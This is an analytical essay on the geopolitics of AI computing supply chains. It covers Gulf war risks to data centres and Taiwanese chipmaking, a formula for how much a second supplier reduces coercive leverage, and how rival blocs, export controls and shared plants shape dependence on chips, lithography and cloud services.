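The 2026 war in Iran tests whether building data centres in new locations makes computing power safer. The war disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. In April, Epoch AI thought a prolonged crisis would probably not derail the expansion of computing power but could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Gulf money also funds projects elsewhere, so a war can delay data centres in countries far from the fighting.

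Data centres in the Gulf are within range of Iranian missiles and drones. War can also make them harder to insure and delay deliveries of replacement equipment. A site in Abu Dhabi therefore adds protection only if the company has enough spare servers elsewhere to move its work when the Gulf becomes dangerous. A company that went to Abu Dhabi because it had run out of power at home probably uses all of its servers every day, so the new site adds another risk of losing capacity.

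The Strait of Hormuz also matters to chip factories in Taiwan, because Qatar ships its liquefied natural gas through it. Taiwan generates more of its electricity from gas than from any other fuel, and it normally gets about 30 per cent of its gas from Qatar. It requires stocks equal to about 11 days of use. If Taiwan lost all Qatari gas and could not replace any, those stocks would cover the shortfall for about 37 days. But it can bid for gas from Australia or the United States, so higher prices are more likely than idle factories.

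Helium is harder to replace. Qatar produces roughly a third of the world's supply as a by-product of its natural gas, and chipmakers use it to cool wafers. Liquid helium slowly boils away, so a factory cannot store it for years as it could gallium. Factories can recycle some of their helium and buy more from the United States, the other large producer, but a long closure would still force them to compete with hospitals, which need helium for MRI scanners.

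Trade statistics for accelerators show none of this. Akimitsu cites research finding that countries are more exposed to foreign disruptions than the usual measures suggest, because links further up the chain are easy to overlook. Other research in the same review finds that disruptions do the most damage when customers need a specific input they cannot easily replace, which makes helium a greater concern than gas.

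The damage would fall mainly on countries outside the war. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the US economy. If a shortage of gas or helium cut Taiwan's chip production, China could therefore lose more than the United States, even though US export controls already deny it the most advanced chips.

The United States produces its own gas and much of the world's helium, so the crisis gives companies another reason to build there. If they move planned data centres from Abu Dhabi to Texas, the data centres will be safer from Iran, but Washington will control even more of the world's computing power. A site in Norway, which has plentiful hydropower, would avoid the strait without adding to the computing power on American soil, although it would probably still run on American chips.

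## Conditions under which dependence spreads

A country that fears a foreign cut-off may need only a second source with a modest share of the market, not a replacement for its main supplier, because a supplier's power grows much faster than its share as it approaches a monopoly. Clayton and colleagues give a formula for this relationship between power and market share in their model of how governments insulate themselves from a dominant state.

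### What a small second supplier can do

Suppose a country buys an input from several foreign suppliers, and one with a share ω of that spending withdraws. Getting the same useful amount from the remaining suppliers then costs

(1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

times as much as before. Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily buyers can use one supplier's version in place of another's. Clayton and colleagues set it at 6 for goods and about 1.8 for financial services. They do not estimate it for AI hardware, so the table shows one input that is easy to replace and one that is hard to replace.

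| Share of the supplier that withdraws | Cost multiple if σ = 6 | Cost multiple if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.82 | 20 |
| 85% | 1.46 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 1.15 | 2 |

When σ is 2, cutting the supplier's share from 95 to 85 per cent lowers the multiple from 20 to 6.7. Cutting it further to 50 per cent lowers the multiple only to 2, so the first purchases from another supplier add the most security. A new supplier with 10 per cent of the spending gains little power, because its withdrawal would raise the buyer's costs by only 11 per cent. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries could become much safer by diversifying at a few chokepoints while keeping most of their trade.

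The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell as much as the buyer wants at unchanged prices, which is reasonable for one small country. Suppose the leader makes 85 per cent of world output and a rival makes the rest. If a country uses 2 per cent of world output and buys 85 per cent of that from the leader, the rival could replace the lost supply by redirecting about 11 per cent of its sales. But if the leader cut off countries that together use half of world output, the shortfall would be nearly three times the rival's whole output. A rival without spare capacity can therefore supply one small buyer by selling less to other customers, but it cannot replace the supply lost by a large group of countries.

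A rival that sells only at home gives foreign buyers no protection. If Chinese companies made 15 per cent of an input and used it all themselves, everyone else would get 100 per cent of theirs from the leader, and the cost in the formula would be infinite. A rival that needs the leader's permission to export does not protect them either, because ω has to include all supply the leader can block.

The formula also describes the medium run, after buyers have had time to rearrange their purchases, so it understates the harm in the first months. The calculations by Clayton and colleagues combine many products, and a country that buys a small share of its goods from China may still get nearly all its gallium there.

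### Seven conditions

Dependence is likely to spread across several blocs if:

1. buyers believe that a cut-off could happen;
2. they or their governments will pay more for long enough to keep a new supplier in business;
3. the market is large enough for two efficient producers;
4. a newcomer can learn the technology before the frontier moves on;
5. software and standards let buyers switch;
6. the suppliers do not share a hidden input that one government controls;
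7. third countries are free to buy from both sides.

Some of these conditions can make up for the absence of others. For example, a government that pays enough can keep a second producer in business in a small market. But subsidies can't make a factory independent if a rival government can still withhold the machines it needs.

### Fear and willingness to pay

A buyer that would lose an amount L if its supply were cut off, and that puts the yearly probability of a cut-off at p, should be willing to pay up to p × L a year for a source that would prevent the loss. If L is $100 million and p is 5 per cent, that is $5 million a year. If a truce lowers p to 1 per cent, it falls to $1 million. A new supplier that needs $3 million a year more than the market price would therefore survive without the truce but close with it.

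Buyers' fear of losing supply fades quickly, as the end of the rare-earth patent surge after 2015 showed. The state that controls a chokepoint can also restore access to some buyers and not others. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls for frontier AI, notes that ad hoc exemptions in June 2026 favoured trusted partners. Partners who regain access have less reason to pay for an alternative, and the countries still excluded have fewer others to share the cost with.

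The extra payment also has to last until the new supplier has recovered its investment. After 2010, buyers' fear lasted long enough for the Mountain Pass mine to reopen, but not long enough to save its owner, Molycorp, from bankruptcy.

### Market size, learning and switching

EUV lithography is an example of a market too small for two producers. ASML sells only around 40 of its most advanced systems a year, at prices starting at roughly $220 million, according to Sim and colleagues. If, for illustration, each maker spent $2 billion a year on development, a single maker would need to recover $50 million per machine, while two makers with equal sales would each need to recover $100 million. Chipmakers would then have to pay almost a quarter more per machine to keep a second supplier, even if it were as skilled as the first.

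National cloud companies face a similar problem. Britain accounts for about 3 per cent of global demand for cloud services. Sim and colleagues cite the collapse of UKCloud, a British-owned provider, as a warning against trying to build a national substitute. The combined market share of European and other allied providers fell from about 26 per cent in 2017 to 10 per cent.

A newcomer's product must also be worth buying by the time it is ready. South Korean companies managed this with hydrogen fluoride but not with EUV photoresist. Newcomers can enter more easily before a technology has settled. In quantum computing, Sim and colleagues count five competing kinds of hardware with no clear favourite, and they think large, reliable machines are unlikely before 2030. Governments can still influence who becomes a supplier. Germany's defence ministry ordered a €67 million system from the British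 company Universal Quantum and secured the intellectual property in it.

Even a good second product fails if customers cannot move to it. Fewer than 1 per cent of British cloud customers switch provider each year, and 59 per cent of organisations say their main concern about the market is how difficult and expensive it is to switch. Rules on moving data help only partly, because many customers have built their software around one provider's services.

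AI models are easier to replace than chips. Services such as OpenRouter and Amazon's Bedrock let developers use many models through one interface. A company can also keep using an open model after its maker stops releasing new ones. Singapore's SEA-LION project adapted the Chinese model Qwen and the American model Llama to South-East Asian languages. Singapore therefore has a choice of models, but it still needs foreign chips to run them.

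### Separate suppliers and free buyers

Under the weakest-link rule, suppliers that share a hidden input count as one independent source. Nvidia and AMD, for example, both rely on TSMC. Chip-design software is another example. Three firms hold 74 per cent of that market, and Akimitsu gives it a concentration index (HHI) of 2,030, the lowest of the chipmaking layers. If Washington can stop all three from selling, counting them as one supplier raises the index to about 5,500. A chip designer with offers from all three would then have only one independent source among them.

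Buyers outside the two blocs must also be free to use both. Bartha observes that states with a chokepoint resist their customers' attempts to diversify, because their leverage depends on those customers having no other supplier. He cites research on small states that finds that great powers dislike such hedging and that opportunities for it are shrinking.

The US Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could bring criminal penalties and the loss of their export privileges, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips*. In September 2026, Malaysia was nevertheless considering Huawei hardware for a $494 million state AI project, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). If it chose them, Malaysia would be the first foreign government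 known to have formally picked Chinese accelerators over American ones.

Huawei has also bid to supply 2,008 Ascend chips for data centres in Egypt. The US State Department responded by assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft (Stan, 2026, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*). The order would take less than 0.2 per cent of Huawei's expected 2026 output, so Huawei could fill a few such orders despite its limited production.

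### Building separately or together

When several countries want protection from the same supplier, each usually wants a plant on its own soil, because its government can command that plant in an emergency and its voters get the jobs. But a smaller number of plants, shared between the countries, could protect them all for less money.

Suppose five countries each need 20 units of an input a year. A plant that makes 20 units costs $0.7 billion, and one that makes 50 costs $1 billion. Five national plants would cost $3.5 billion and have no spare capacity, so an accident at one would leave the group short. Three shared plants would cost $3 billion and make 150 units. Losing one would leave 100, enough for all five countries, as long as the host countries kept exporting.

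*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (Kranz, 2026) models two countries that each want to produce enough of a group of strategic products. When each sets its own tariffs and export subsidies, the country that imports more reaches its target, but at most half of the products still cross a border. Both governments rely too much on tariffs because tariffs bring in revenue, while export subsidies cost taxpayers money and partly benefit foreigners.

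Kranz proposes certificates instead. An importer must hand in one certificate for each unit it imports, and an exporter earns one for each unit it exports and can sell it. The government also auctions a fixed number of certificates. A country that uses 100 units and wants to make at least 80 would auction 20. Its imports could then exceed its exports by at most 20, so its production could not fall below 80, however heavily another country subsidised its own exports. In the model, the country meets the same target as before and every product is still traded.

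This guarantee holds only if the country can make the goods itself when necessary, which rules out EUV scanners. Each country also combines its aims into a single target, so a surplus of one product can offset a shortage of another, even though extra gallium cannot replace missing memory chips. Governments could reduce this problem by giving products different weights. They could also require certificates for domestic production that relies on fragile foreign inputs, so a European refinery that uses Chinese equipment would not count as fully secure.

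Governments have simpler tools as well, and these suit different inputs.

| Measure | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| National plant | An efficient plant is small | High cost, and one site can fail |
| Joint purchasing | Each buyer is too small to fill a new plant | Needs a second supplier to buy from |
| Stockpile | The input keeps well and new supply takes months | Runs out |
| Binding supply promise | Partners are good at making different things | The host may break it in a shortage |

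Joint purchasing could help with gallium, since a single planned Greek plant would cover Europe's needs. Sim and colleagues suggest that Britain could pool its demand for cloud services with the European Union, but they expect limited results because there are few realistic alternative suppliers.

A stockpile can cover the year or so it takes to build a new gallium plant, but not the decade or more it would take to develop a rival EUV scanner. Finished accelerators also make a poor long-term reserve because they soon become outdated.

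Shared plants depend on supply promises, which governments are most tempted to break when supplies are short everywhere. In 2020, for example, China kept masks for its own people. A promise is more believable if the host needs something from its customers in return, or if the customers already hold part of the output on their own territory. A promise can also protect customers who never invoke it. In Kranz's model of coercion, a state can extract less from a target that has reliable supply from third countries. A group that cannot agree on binding promises will probably end up with national plants despite their cost.

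### How a dominant supplier keeps rivals out

Clayton and colleagues show why a state that wants leverage might subsidise its exports, even though a country with market power can usually gain by raising their price. Cheap goods discourage other countries from making their own, which leaves them more exposed to a later threat. Subsidies work best when rivals need scale to become efficient and customers choose mainly on price, as in gallium. They work less well against a plant with a guaranteed price floor.

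Washington has tried a similar approach with chips. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased licensing for Nvidia's H200, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said controlled sales to China would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, objected that the rule would let China buy almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice what its factories were expected to make that year. Epoch AI's later estimate of Huawei's output implies that the sales would have roughly doubled China's supply, a smaller increase but still a large concession for keeping customers. Beijing then restricted the imports, and sales can discourage a rival supplier only if the buyer's government allows them.

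A supplier country can also keep customers by restricting them less, if they believe the restraint will last. The US AI Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips the middle tier could buy. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this would push countries such as Malaysia and India towards open-source AI and a rival technology led by China. The Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before it was to take effect. This removed one reason for countries to look for an alternative, but the same announcement included the department's warning about Ascend chips, which made using that alternative riskier.

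Companies often have a stronger interest in restraint than their governments do. ASML has so few large customers that losing a key market could, in the extreme case Sim and colleagues describe, cause it to collapse.

A supplier can also tie products together. In March 2026 the US government invited groups of companies to propose "full-stack" AI packages for export, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). Such a package can save a country with few specialists a lot of work. It can also shut out a rival that is competitive in only one layer, because that rival's product has to fit a system designed by someone else. Tying works best when customers value convenience and no competitor has a complete package, and less well when the buyer insists on open interfaces.

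A dominant state can also press customers to drop a rival's product. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives the example of an American threat against European firms that use Huawei's technology. Suppose each of ten firms gains 10 from the technology if all of them use it but only 4 if the others leave, and each would lose 6 without American supplies. A firm that expects the others to comply will give up a gain of 4 to avoid a loss of 6. A government bargaining for all ten would refuse, because together they gain 100 from the technology and would lose 60 without American supplies.

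Washington can still make the government comply by threatening losses in other industries. If a cut-off would cost those industries 50, the total loss becomes 110, and the government gives in. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) trace a dominant state's power to this ability to coordinate threats across relationships in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*. A second supplier of chips therefore protects a country less if the dominant state also controls the country's access to banking or software.

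### Several blocs or several captive markets

Suppose two blocs each supply half the world's accelerators. If every country buys half from each, the concentration index is 5,000 for the world and for each buyer. If half the countries buy only from one bloc and half only from the other, the world index is still 5,000, but every buyer's index is 10,000. In the second case, each bloc has a captive market, with fewer countries to threaten but much more power over them.

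*The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) argues that rivalry can protect buyers. In its model, two dominant states compete over countries that buy from both. Suppose such a country earns 100 with both blocs' supplies, 90 with only bloc A's and 85 with only bloc B's. Each bloc can demand no more than the country would lose without its supplies, which is 15 for bloc A and 10 for bloc B, so the country keeps at least 75. A country that can use only one bloc's supplies earns nothing without them, so that bloc can take all of the country's earnings from them.

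Having several blocs reduces coercion only when they compete in the same layer. If bloc A's chips are worth 60 to a country and bloc B's minerals are worth 40, and neither can replace the other, A can demand 60 and B can demand 40. The country is then as exposed as if it were captive to both.

Export controls between the blocs can also hurt countries that buy from both. American controls make Huawei's chips scarcer and more expensive, which leaves Malaysia or Egypt with a weaker alternative if Washington threatens them. The model also includes an offsetting effect, because each bloc tries to make its own products attractive and the blocs' demands on the buyer partly cancel out.

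The model does not include the possibility that a bloc requires a country to give up the other bloc's products to keep access to its own. Such a demand would do much to create captive markets, though it may do little harm before the country has chosen a supplier. If A's system is worth 90 to the country and B's is worth 85, A must leave the country with at least 85 to win the contract, so it can demand at most 5. But once the country has trained its engineers and written its software for A's system, switching to B might leave it with only 30. A could then demand up to 60.

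Egypt has not yet reached that point, and Huawei's bid has already prompted an American counter-offer. Egypt would be wise to settle future prices, spare parts and the right to connect other equipment while both sides are still competing.

The position of countries between rival blocs may not last. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) models three blocs, one of which connects the two rivals. The connecting countries gain most when the rivals are partly separated, because investment that would have gone directly from one rival to the other passes through the connecting countries instead. That gain shrinks as the rivals close themselves off further.

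For accelerators, captive markets currently look more likely than open competition, because Huawei exports few chips, Washington discourages their use, and switching software is expensive. Malaysia may provide an early test. If it installs Huawei's chips and can still get American licences for Nvidia's, two blocs will compete for its business. If it has to choose between them, it will still depend on a single bloc, even though a second supplier has entered the world market.
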